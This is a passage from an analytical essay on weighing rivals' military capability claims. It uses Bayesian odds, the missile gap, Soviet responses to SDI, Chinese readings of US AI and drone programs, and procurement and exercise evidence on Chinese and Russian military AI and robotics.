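In Fearon's model, a claim that carries no risk for the speaker doesn't change the odds that it is true. Real announcements usually carry a small risk of embarrassment for leaders, so they deserve some weight. Suppose a rival announces that it has fielded drones that find tanks by themselves. Before the announcement, an analyst put the odds that it had done so at 1 to 3, a 25 percent chance. The analyst thinks the rival would make this announcement 60 percent of the time if it had fielded the drones and 40 percent of the time if it hadn't. The announcement is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the drones are in service. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 3, or 1 to 2, a 33 percent chance.

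The analyst then obtains photographs of a brigade training with the drones under jamming. Such evidence would turn up 60 percent of the time if the rival had fielded them and 10 percent of the time if it hadn't, which makes it six times likelier in the first case. The odds rise from 1 to 2 to 6 to 2, or 75 percent. The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 imaginary rivals:

| What the analyst knows | Rivals with fielded drones | Rivals without them | Chance that the drones are fielded |
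|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| The rival made the speech | 15 | 30 | 33% |
| Speech, and photographs of training | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Speech, but a search found no training | 6 | 27 | 18% |

The photographs count for so much partly because they don't depend on the speech, unlike newspaper reports of it. An analyst who counted the speech and two reports of it as three separate pieces of evidence would reach 53 percent, even though the reports add no new information.

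How much a failed search means depends on how good the search was. Suppose the analyst's satellites would reveal only 6 percent of brigades that have the drones, and would wrongly suggest drones in 1 percent of those that don't. A sighting would be six times as likely if a brigade had the drones than if it didn't. But finding nothing would lower the chance that the brigade has them only from 33 percent to 32, because the analyst would probably have found nothing either way.

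An announcement can even be evidence that a rival lacks a capability. If this rival usually hid its best weapons, it might be only half as likely to make the speech when it had the drones as when it didn't. The speech would then lower the chance that it had them from 25 percent to 14 percent. All these inputs are judgments, but writing them down lets a colleague challenge the one that matters most.

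An analyst can think a claim is probably false and still recommend preparing for it. Suppose needless preparation would waste $1 billion and being caught unready would cost $2.5 billion. If the analyst saw a 25 percent chance before the speech that the rival had the capability, the expected loss from doing nothing was 25 percent of $2.5 billion, or about $630 million. The expected waste from preparing was 75 percent of $1 billion, or $750 million, so waiting was cheaper. If the speech raises the chance to 33 percent, the expected loss rises to about $830 million and the expected waste falls to about $670 million, so preparing is cheaper.

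If the claim has a 33 percent chance of being true, it is twice as likely to be false. Preparing is then worthwhile if being caught unready would do more than twice as much harm as preparing needlessly. At 25 percent, being caught unready would have to do more than three times as much harm, and at 75 percent, more than a third as much. A bluff can therefore change a rival's budget even if most analysts don't believe it.

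### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears, saying in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production" of these missiles. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact, although analysts had seen tests but no mass production.

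Bird and Bird's collection compares the projections in an estimate approved in February 1960 with the numbers that analysts worked out later:

| Date | Actual launchers | Launchers projected by most US agencies | Launchers projected by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The projection for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Sources differ on the true count, but only slightly compared with the size of that error. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* puts it at two deployed missiles at the end of 1960.

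There were warning signs. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July 1959, but when it met that August there had been only 15. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range itself. Analysts decided that a lack of firm evidence did not mean a lack of missiles. That was reasonable, because American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, but it gave them no reason to believe there were 140 launchers. Without firm evidence, they had relied on what Soviet factories could probably build and what they assumed Soviet leaders would want.

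By 1961 American analysts believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to concentrate on a better model. Tests of the first missile had been good evidence that it worked, but poor evidence that units would receive it in large numbers. An analyst today could make the same mistake by treating a rival's successful AI trial as evidence that the system will be widely fielded.

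Institutional interests affected the estimates too. The Air Force, which would gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest. According to the CIA's history, the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers, but defense planners needed them. The published ranges were far too narrow given how little the estimators knew.

New evidence settled the matter within about a year. The first successful American spy satellite mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them the missile gap was a hoax. That September, the US intelligence estimate published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the figure to between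 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and put it at about 50.

Even the new range was too high. But the same document forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the later count was 91. It also put Soviet strength in medium-range missiles at 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Europe. Khrushchev had bluffed about the missiles that could reach the United States, but he had a large force that could reach its allies. Anyone who dismissed every Soviet missile claim after the bluff was exposed would have seriously underestimated that force.

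### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The Soviets had to judge President Reagan's announcement in March 1983 that the United States would develop defenses against ballistic missiles. The resulting research program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party's leadership on the defense industry.

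Early on, a Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In July 1985 the leadership nevertheless approved two large research programs on missile defense and space weapons. The decision didn't commit the country to deploying anything. Podvig found that most of the projects in these programs already existed, and that the defense industry was using SDI to get money for them.

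Skif, one of these projects, shows that even hardware can mislead. It was a plan for an orbital laser weapon that would attack satellites. To speed up the first flight, officials ordered a spacecraft that would be little more than a mock-up. It weighed 80 tons, so a foreign analyst might easily have taken it for a working weapon. Before the launch in May 1987, Soviet leaders cancelled the weapons-related experiments on board, which would have undermined their case for banning weapons in space. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit.

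Soviet leaders objected strongly to SDI even though their scientists doubted that it would work. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative*, argues that the leaders feared orbiting lasers that might strike targets on the ground with almost no warning, rather than a missile shield. American physicists who studied such attacks in 1986 considered them feasible but much less effective than using nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev had already told Reagan in 1985 that states judge a weapon by its capabilities, not its publicly stated mission. This is the reasoning behind the preparation threshold, since even a small chance of a disarming attack would justify a great deal of preparation.

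Soviet leaders eventually chose a cheaper response than copying SDI. In July 1987 the defense industry presented plans to shorten the time that missile engines burned, spin missiles so that a laser could not heat one spot, add better decoys and attack the satellites that SDI would need. Most of this used proven technology. Podvig concludes that the plans gave leaders the confidence to pursue arms cuts without first getting limits on SDI, although Westwick traces Soviet anxiety about it into 1989. The leaders kept the missile countermeasures as contingency plans and never carried them out. A planner facing a doubtful AI claim can similarly design a response now and pay for most of it only if better evidence appears.

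Some Americans had tried to make missile defense look better than it was. In 1983 and 1984, the Army tested an interceptor meant to destroy a warhead by colliding with it, flying four tests in what it called the Homing Overlay Experiment. Scientists from the project later told a newspaper that the Army had rigged the fourth test, the only one the Pentagon reported as a success, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*.

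GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) reports that the Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits to influence Soviet perceptions, but had not faked a successful test. The plan was in place for the first two interceptor tests but did not affect their results, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. In the fourth, the interceptor found the target with its own infrared sensor and hit it. The Pentagon had made the target easier for the sensor to see, which GAO considered reasonable given doubts about how well the sensor would perform. But the Pentagon had not told Congress about this or about the deception plan.

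A Soviet analyst would have been wrong either to dismiss the fourth test as a fake or to take it as proof that the interceptor could hit an ordinary warhead. The episode also shows that a state trying to mislead an enemy can mislead its own legislators, who see the same test results.

### Does exaggeration deter?

Khrushchev believed that exaggerating Soviet missile strength could deter the United States. According to the Arms Control Association, he told his son that the actual number of missiles "wasn't so important" as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. His reasoning is sound in the short run, because an enemy who sees even a one-in-three chance of disaster may hold back. It is much harder to show that his boasts prevented an attack, since the United States may never have intended one.

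Khrushchev's missile boasts don't seem to have won him much. Around the time of his claim about mass production, he was pressing the West to accept a German peace treaty on his terms within six months. NATO stayed united, and the campaign faded. The Soviet advances of 1957 also led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen programs for strategic attack. Sputnik and the first ICBM test were real achievements, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the boasting. But the United States had at least as many deployed ICBMs as the Soviet Union throughout the supposed missile gap, so Khrushchev was giving the stronger side another reason to build.

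Podvig's evidence counts heavily against the claim, made by supporters of SDI, that the program forced Moscow into concessions by threatening a race the Soviet economy could not sustain. The Soviet Union did not significantly change its negotiating positions when it returned to arms talks, and Podvig finds no sign that its response to SDI added substantially to the economic burden of its military spending. The Soviet Union also kept investing in missiles. One design from 1987, a warhead that glides through the atmosphere to evade defenses, was flight-tested in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004. SDI is an imperfect test of whether exaggeration works, however, because it was a serious research program and not simply a bluff.

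SDI worried Soviet leaders. Gorbachev asked his advisers in 1986 whether they should be less afraid of it, and a Soviet scientist, Roald Sagdeev, later said, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." But the main effects of the fear were to strengthen officials who wanted new weapons and to make arms control harder.

Being caught bluffing can also make a rival's later true claims useless. Suppose that after catching a bluff, analysts decide that the rival is equally likely to announce a system whether or not it has one. In the drone example, they would still put the chance that the rival has the system at 25 percent after its next speech, even if the speech were true. To be believed, the rival would have to demonstrate the system and perhaps reveal how it works. Fearon notes that a state may even fight a war to prove a strength that others doubt.

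Exaggeration is most likely to succeed over a short period, against a rival that can't check the claim or respond cheaply. Claims about AI are harder to check, so leaders will be tempted to bluff. But many responses to military AI, such as jammers, decoys and better camouflage, also work against ordinary weapons. A rival that buys them because of a bluff wastes little money, and they may make the bluffing state's real systems less effective.

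## How Chinese military writers read American programs

The Pentagon aimed many of its announcements at China. Hicks hoped a public target for Replicator would help deter Beijing, and officials called the first version of CJADC2 a signal to Beijing. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, keeps its intelligence estimates secret, so outsiders can't know how much its planners believed either claim. But PLA officers, defense engineers and state newspapers publish a lot about American programs, and American research institutes study and translate some of it.

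### Who is writing, and for whom

The value of a Chinese article as evidence depends heavily on where it appeared. The Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper for the general public. PLA Daily represents the views of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Solen explains in *Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations* (2020) that PLA newspapers print articles under individual authors' names but none that contradict the commission. A PLA Daily article therefore shows what an officer is allowed to say, not necessarily what planners have decided.

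Officers and engineers write more freely about technical problems in academic journals, but many of them work on the systems they recommend and would gain from larger budgets. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers for the research organization RAND. They warn that such articles may not match what PLA units do.

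Internal journals are probably more candid, but few reach foreign readers. In July 2026 the US Naval War College translated an article from one, *The U.S. Marine Corps Concept for 'Stand-In Forces'*, by the PLA writers Yue, Wang and Li. They treat the concept as a threat that China must answer. The article is rare evidence of how PLA officers write for each other, though it concerns Marine units and not any of the three programs.

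### Early doubts about JADC2

JADC2 supports a way of fighting that American forces have successively called Multi-Domain Battle, Multi-Domain Operations, and Joint All-Domain Operations. Solen collected PLA commentary on all three versions. The writers in PLA newspapers described the ideas accurately and none attacked their logic, but most doubted that the Americans could carry them out.

| Writers | Date | Standing | Obstacles they saw |
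|---|---|---|---|
| Mu Xiaoming | May 2017 | Teacher at a PLA political institute | Separate buying systems; an army chasing funds |
| Wu Zhonghe and Zhu Xiaoning | November 2017 | Zhu apparently at a PLA Army college | Service rivalry, which they thought would speed the idea up |
| Gao Kai and Dan Chunjin | October 2018 | Writers in a PLA newspaper | "Deep-rooted" rivalry, cost, unprepared commanders |
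| *Military Commanding Heights* | January 2020 | PLA television program | Cost; combining different contractors' systems; allies unwilling to host units |
| Li Mengyuan and Zheng Dazhuang | May 2020 | Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, in PLA Daily | Bandwidth, false data, rivalry, limited funds |

These skeptics were judging American concept papers, not fielded systems, against what they knew of American bureaucracy, and they judged well. Li and Zheng expected the services to put their own needs ahead of joint ones when money was short, and GAO found the same thing five years later. The skeptics' view was closer to the truth than the belief that the Pentagon would soon connect every sensor to every shooter.

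Other writers were more impressed. Three researchers at the same academy cited unnamed analysts who were astonished at how fast the concept had developed. The analysts expected US Army and Marine forces in East Asia to "present a challenge" to China once the Americans began building the capability in earnest. USCC's *China's Evolving Counter-Intervention Capabilities* (2024), from a commission that advises Congress, reports that Chinese analysts think dispersed and better-connected US forces could be harder to destroy. A 2024 paper by Xu, of the Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology, says joint all-domain operations speed up command and make better use of resources. The Pentagon promises the same benefits, and the paper's abstract presents them as properties of the concept, not as results from any unit.

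Maven is the most widely used of the three American programs, but there appears to be no published translation of a PLA assessment of it. Chinese officers do write about the same task. Wang and colleagues found that PLA Daily ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen kill chains, and that Major General Zeng Haiqing had described "instant kills" by intelligent combat systems. But these articles discuss what the PLA should build. The PLA may still have studied Maven, since a serious study of how American headquarters choose targets would probably be secret.

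### Public scorn for Replicator, and private respect

In August 2023, the month Hicks announced Replicator, US commanders in the Pacific first used the word "Hellscape" for a Taiwan Strait full of drones. A year later Wu Qian, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman, responded that anyone who wanted to turn other people's homes into a hellscape should first be ready to go to hell. Du Wenlong, a retired PLA officer who comments on military affairs for state media, called the plan a "placebo" for Taiwan's government. He argued that the United States could not build enough drones because 75 percent of the world's drone parts come from China.

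The percentage is Du's own, but the shortage of non-Chinese parts that later slowed the Drone Dominance Program suggests he had found a real weakness. Chinese media went further, claiming that the drones at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024 had made Washington scale back its plans. Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Unveils New Unmanned Weapons Aimed at Taiwan at the Zhuhai Airshow*, which collects these statements, notes that no American outlet had reported such a change.

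Easton (2026), in *Crossing a Hellscape*, a study for the Naval War College, found that many Chinese military experts take Replicator seriously and see large numbers of cheap drones as one of the keys to future war. Some also suspect that the program is a ploy to weaken China's resolve and make it spend money on defenses. The experts propose countering the drones with lasers on ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines. Easton concludes that Party authorities find the American ideas worrying but are probably not convinced that the Americans have made them work.

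In an earlier study, Solen thought that angry attacks on an American concept would suggest that the PLA saw it as a threat, and he found none against joint all-domain operations. By that standard, the insults against Hellscape suggest that it worried Beijing more. The test is imperfect because a spokesman would probably denounce any American plan to fight over Taiwan, however weak.

News of Replicator's progress reached ordinary Chinese readers through the Global Times. In June 2024, *US Releases Some Details of the 'Replicator' Plan* (Chen Shan, 2024) relayed American reports that the Army would buy more than 1,000 Switchblade 600 drones the next year. Chen also cited American media reports that Switchblades in Ukraine often lost contact with their operators under Russian jamming.

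After the August 2025 deadline, *US Military's Uncrewed Equipment Plans Suffer One Setback After Another* (Wu Yan, 2025) retold a Wall Street Journal investigation within days of its publication. It reports that three of the dozen or so systems were chosen before they were finished, that a US Army intelligence center had judged Switchblades vulnerable to jamming, and that an uncrewed boat had lost its steering at a demonstration in August. It gives no Chinese estimate of how many systems units received. It also repeats, almost word for word, a passage from Chen's article in which unnamed critics call Replicator a "huge bet" because China is better at mass production, so the two articles are not independent judgments.

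### Multi-Domain Precision Warfare

The Chinese plan most likely to have been shaped by an American announcement is a PLA concept called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. The Pentagon's annual report on China, which Erickson (2024) quotes, calls it a new "core operational concept". The PLA would link its command, communications and intelligence in one network, use it to find weak points in an enemy's forces, and strike them precisely. Warrior Maven's *China's New Multi-Domain Precision Warfare Operational Concept Completely Mirrors US Strategy* quotes the Pentagon as expecting the PLA to test and improve such concepts in simulations, war games and exercises. The concept is a plan and doesn't show that any Chinese unit can fight this way.

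C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* (2023) reported that US officials thought a need to counter JADC2 was driving the Chinese effort. Air & Space Forces Magazine called that effort "clearly patterned" on the American concept. Neither judgment is a Chinese statement of motive, and Pentagon officials who wanted money for JADC2 had a reason to present it as something China feared.

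The dates allow for influence but also show that the PLA wanted connected forces long before JADC2:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | | PLA strategists conclude that linking forces matters as much as better weapons |
| December 2015 | | Xi Jinping orders the PLA's ground force to move toward "all-domain operations" |
| October 2016 | Army publishes its paper on Multi-Domain Battle | More than 400 people attend a PLA seminar on all-domain operations |
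| October 2017 | | Xi makes network-based joint operations and all-domain operations goals for the PLA |
| 2019 | Pentagon begins JADC2 | |
| 2021 | | PLA publishes Multi-Domain Precision Warfare |

The first entry comes from Kim (2026), in *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare*, and the 2017 goals come from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, or NIDS (2022). The Chinese phrase is less similar to the American one than it looks. Solen notes that PLA writers used "domain" for a region of the world as well as for air, sea or space, so Xi's 2015 order may have called for an army that could fight anywhere. Solen also doubts that the 2016 seminar was merely a reaction to the American paper of the same month, because the seminar had already worked out what each Chinese service would contribute.

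Chinese writers probably did borrow some American ideas. Wu and Zhu analyzed Multi-Domain Battle in November 2017 and published their own proposal for Chinese all-domain operations five months later. Like the American concept, it called for creating and exploiting brief opportunities across domains. But the Chinese articles that Solen read left out mission command, the American practice of letting junior commanders act on their superior's intent when communications fail. The American concept depends on mission command to work under jamming, so these writers were probably not copying the whole design.

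Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, since two armed forces with satellites, missiles and computer networks are likely to reach similar designs independently. An analyst might start with even odds that JADC2 shaped the Chinese concept, and expect this much similarity 90 percent of the time if it did and 70 percent of the time if it didn't. The resemblance would then raise the chance of influence only from 50 to 56 percent.

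A Chinese planning document that gave JADC2 as the reason for a purchase would be much better evidence, as would a Chinese project that began soon after an American announcement and changed when the Americans changed their goal. For instance, the Pentagon replaced its early slogan with 12 functions in 2024, and a PLA that was following closely might revise its own requirements to match. No public source shows that the JADC2 announcement changed what the PLA bought. The safest conclusion is that decades of watching American forces shaped Chinese thinking and that JADC2 may have reinforced it.

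Ditter's 2025 study for the research organization CNA, *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, cites a 2021 article from the journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The article called for faster work on military drone swarms because of the "realistic threat" from American advances. The university does drone swarm research itself, so the threat was also an argument for funding, as SDI was for the Soviet defense industry.

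That article came out two years before Hicks's speech, so Replicator can't have prompted it. By then a Chinese state company had tested a launcher for up to 200 drones. Analysts quoted in Lau's *Is US replicating what China's been doing for a decade* thought the Americans were catching up with China.

### Who is misled when the audits are public?

Ditter found that PLA researchers search American defense publications for weaknesses. A 2023 article in Weapon, a popular magazine sponsored by the state arms maker NORINCO, said that a US Navy project for a drone "mothership" had stalled because of bureaucracy and the difficulty of controlling drones from a ship. It called Chinese progress "quite encouraging" by comparison. Another Chinese journal repeated a result from the US Naval Postgraduate School, where an average of 2.8 drones got through in simulations of eight attacking a destroyer with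 the Aegis air defense system.

Chinese analysts follow American programs closely enough to find corrections as easily as the original claims. GAO's audit of CJADC2 is public, but it appeared almost 14 months after Hicks declared the first version ready. Until then, the analysts had only her statement, American reporters' doubts and their own skepticism. The audit could also mislead them if they relied on it for too long, because Maven has spread since it was published.

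Readers who rely on American strategy papers are easier to mislead. *Development of the Intelligent Unmanned Systems of US Military*, a 2024 Chinese journal article, praises the United States for promptly turning technical advantages into usable capability. This praise is fair for the large drones that American forces have flown in combat for years, but not for Replicator. The article presents American experience as a model for China, so praising it also helped the article's argument.

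China's political leaders may be at greater risk of being misled than their officers. *Taming the Hegemon* (Wuthnow 2025) suggests that civilian leaders might one day think American intervention over Taiwan less likely than their military advisers do. A leader who reads in China's main military outlet that the United States is a "paper tiger" could take Replicator's missed deadline as proof. Americans and their allies can instead overestimate American capability if they hear speeches about a program but don't read the audits of it.

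Public auditing also makes working programs more believable. Suppose a Chinese analyst gives a new American program a 50 percent chance of working as announced, and auditors publicly criticize 70 percent of failing programs and 10 percent of working ones within two years. A working program then has a 90 percent chance of going two years without criticism, compared with 30 percent for a failing one. If two years pass without criticism, the analyst's estimate rises to 75 percent. If auditors published nothing, the lack of criticism would not be evidence, and the estimate would stay at 50 percent.

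This benefit disappears when the results are secret, as they are for the DOD Office of Inspector General's evaluation of Replicator. Publicly describing a weakness also helps an enemy exploit it. Some of the Chinese experts in Easton's study recommend electronic warfare, and the American reports that the Global Times relayed described the Switchblade as vulnerable to it.

### Preparing for the worst or waiting for proof

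Chinese planners might treat American announcements as a worst case and build forces to counter them. Wuthnow's study offers some support for this, since it shows that PLA analysts have assumed for decades that US forces would intervene over Taiwan and might strike the Chinese mainland, even as they came to see American power as declining. They regard this assumption as prudent planning, and the same logic can justify preparing for an unlikely capability.

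CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many of their authors also worried that the PLA trailed the United States in developing and fielding AI. Its author, Sam Bresnick, told Lawfare that Chinese experts worry the gap may be widening, while Americans worry about China catching up. In 2024, a Chinese technical journal said that the navy's fleets were "in urgent need" of an affordable defense against small drone swarms and uncrewed boats.

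But Chinese writers can assume that the United States will fight without assuming that Replicator will work. They may discount the speeches and follow budgets, exercises and combat instead. Zhang, Sun and Hu's *Research on Integrated Defense Against Precision Strikes by the Powerful Enemy*, which the Naval War College translated in August 2026, draws on air force officers' study of more than a dozen American-led conflicts. Other authors whom Ditter cites take detailed lessons from Ukraine, such as the need to practice drone attack and defense regularly. A Chinese financial forecast assumed that China would spend the same share of its defense budget on military drones as the United States, about 0.4 percent, and so estimated the Chinese market at 6 billion yuan ($840 million) in 2023.

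The public evidence fits the second reading better on schedules and quantities, and the first better on the basic threat. A planner can be certain that cheap drones will appear in the Taiwan Strait and still doubt that the Pentagon will field thousands by a given month. The responses that Chinese experts recommend make sense under either reading, because lasers and jammers work against Taiwan's drones as well as American ones. PLA purchases could help distinguish the readings by showing whether the American announcement or combat mattered more. Orders that matched Replicator's target and were cut after the Pentagon missed it would point to the announcement, while orders that rose after successful drone attacks in Ukraine, whatever the Pentagon promised, would point to combat.

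American headquarters used Maven in a large campaign during the 2026 war with Iran, which should have been more persuasive to Chinese military writers than any speech. But no translated PLA study of Maven's role seems to have appeared. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) says the PLA has shown that it will develop uncrewed systems in response to what it sees in Ukraine and the Middle East, but also describes institutional inertia in how it learns. McCauley's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (2026) analyzes a March 17 PLA Daily article on winning with large drone swarms. The article appeared during the war with Iran but was not necessarily a reaction to it, since Chinese writers had been making similar arguments for years.

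Research and translation take time, so a lack of published Chinese assessments nine months after the war is weak evidence either way. Exercises may be a better early sign. If Chinese units start to practice cutting the cloud connections that Maven's users need, or fooling software that searches satellite images, their commanders have probably decided that the system is worth countering.

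## Estimating what China and Russia have fielded behind their claims

Neither China nor Russia has a public auditor like GAO, so analysts must piece together each stage of a program from weaker sources. A sensible order for examining them is procurement notices, research papers and patents, parades, exercises, reports from units, the military's self-criticism, and combat. Procurement notices and papers are plentiful but appear early in a program, so they reveal less about what soldiers can use than the scarcer unit reports and combat evidence. Exercises fall between these, and Chinese ones can help outsiders judge how much AI the PLA's units have.

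### China's goals

The PLA uses the term "intelligentized" warfare for war shaped by AI, and Xi Jinping called for faster progress toward it in his reports to the last two Communist Party congresses. The Pentagon believes China expects a revolution in military affairs once armed forces "fully integrate" AI, big data and advanced computing, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. The nearest deadline is 2027, the target year for a "centennial military building goal" that Xi set out in October 2020, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026).

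These goals give no public number of AI systems and name no task that a unit must be able to perform. As with CJADC2, outsiders can check only particular functions. Two useful ones to check are language models that help commanders make decisions and swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with each other.

### Requests and contracts

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 public AI-related requests for bids that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and reviewed a large subset by hand.

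One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for several "large foundation models" that would work together on video, speech and text from news and government sources. Others concerned moving data within swarms of different kinds of drones. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA wants decision-support software partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgment.

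A request proves only that some part of the PLA wanted a system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon, so many were probably for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues say the requests don't show which projects worked or which the PLA adopted. Other researchers can't easily check the findings, because the documents are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them.

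An award notice shows that a project has reached the next stage, a contract. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analyzed 2,857 award notices from the same two years, won by 1,560 organizations. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, or roughly the price of two of Replicator's Switchblade 600s. The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though the study reports the increase as 16 percent.

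Procurement records can overstate or understate military AI activity. McFaul and colleagues counted virtual reality and smart manufacturing as AI-related, so the total overstates spending on AI for combat. But their data excludes secret contracts and lacks a set of notices from early 2023. They also note that a company that does well on a public contract may win further work through private ones. A successful prototype could therefore disappear from the public record when the PLA starts buying it in quantity. For the same reasons, the gap between 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards does not show that two-thirds of the projects failed.

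Georgetown's CSET had earlier tried a similar method in *Harnessed Lightning*, which analyzed 343 AI contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020. CSET judged that the PLA was spending roughly as much on AI as the US military. That estimate covers only spending, and usable drones can lag far behind funding, as they did in Replicator.

### Papers, patents and the Pentagon's verbs

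Papers and patents show what researchers are trying to build and which tools they have. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, Reuters, 2026) reviewed more than 80 of them and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems for defense work. This is good evidence of research, but an inventor can patent a method that no unit ever uses, and researchers have a career incentive to report promising results. Secret projects usually produce neither papers nor patents, so finding none on a subject is weak evidence that no project exists.

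The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, released in December 2025, also does not say that PLA units use language models. It found that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with leading American models in 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), the Pentagon wrote that China's ties between civilian and military research give the PLA "an opportunity" to use these advances. The Pentagon also described continued Chinese investment in AI for drones, intelligence, decision-making and cyber operations.

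The report's omissions also need careful interpretation. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that this edition concentrates on new developments instead of repeating earlier analysis. A capability it omits may therefore have been covered in an earlier edition.

### Parades and exercises

A vehicle's appearance in a parade shows only that it was built and can be moved. Russia paraded the Uran-9, a robot resembling a small tank, in May 2018. A month earlier, a Defense Ministry researcher had told a conference that it had performed badly in Syria.

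Exercises are better evidence because crews must operate the equipment, but organizers choose the conditions and what to publicize. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon found that China used official accounts, and others impersonating Taiwanese citizens, to exaggerate the PLA's abilities during exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024. Videos of swarms are especially easy to misread because hundreds of drones can follow preprogrammed routes, as in a light show, without reacting to each other. A swarm that still completes its task after losing several drones or its radio link is stronger evidence.

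### Reports from units and the PLA's own critics

Foreigners who meet Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land can describe how units behave outside staged displays. For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed such people from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, and concluded that the PLA could struggle in wartime to find and attack targets it had not planned for. Software like Maven is meant to speed up this task, so the finding is weak evidence against wide and effective use of a Chinese equivalent. The evidence is weak because a foreign pilot can't see which programs a Chinese headquarters is running.

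Jones and colleagues also list falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the effects of corruption. Chinese leaders may therefore overestimate their own units' proficiency, as American commanders can when subordinates report training that never happened.

Chinese experts describe other problems themselves. In the 59 journal articles covered by CSET's 2024 study, they doubted that the PLA could make AI trustworthy, protect its networks and keep communicating in an intense war. They also worried about military data, advanced sensors, and weak standards and testing. In a country that controls its press, such admissions are more persuasive than boasts, though an expert who wants research money has reason to describe unsolved problems. The articles also predate the recent advances in language models.

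The complaint about testing matters most because, if the PLA tests its software poorly, even a spy with access to its internal ratings could misjudge how well the software works.

The public record proves that China has researched and requested both military language models and drone swarms, and has run some hardware trials, including a state company's tests of a drone launcher. Some Chinese headquarters probably already use language models for staff work, since commercial ones are cheap and easy to install. There is much less reason to believe that ordinary units can fly a swarm that coordinates itself under jamming. Neither capability can be checked against combat evidence yet, because China has not recently fought a major war in which an enemy could recover its equipment.

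### Russia's 30 percent

In December 2014, Russian deputy defense minister Pavel Popov said that the ministry had approved a program to create advanced military robots by 2025, according to Al Defaiya's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014). Defense Update later reported Russia's best-known robotics target, which was to make about 30 percent of its "combat power" remotely controlled or robotic within ten years, and said the country's Military Industrial Committee had approved it. The article is undated, but The Dragon's Tales' *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016) reposted it in January 2016.

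Sources word Russia's 30 percent target differently. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas 2021) cites a 2017 article in the Russian army's journal by an S. Popov, who expected robots to make up 30 percent of the army's "weaponry and hardware" by 2025. Army Recognition gives the "combat power" version in its own words, beside a quotation from Pavel Popov that doesn't include it. A Russian expert quoted in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey et al. 2021) attributed a 30 percent goal to the United States, for its combat vehicles by 2030. A Russian military journal did publish the Russian target, but it is less certain that the government formally adopted it, or in which version.

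Whether Russia met the target depends on what an analyst counts. An army with 10,000 crewed vehicles would need about 4,300 robots for them to make up 30 percent of the total. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov said that Russian forces received "several hundred" ground robots in 2024 and would receive about ten times as many in 2025, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet*. If all of those arrived, Russia might approach 30 percent by raw count. But the most widely deployed model, the Kuryer, is a small tracked carrier for loads of up to 200 kilograms and shouldn't be counted as equal to a tank.

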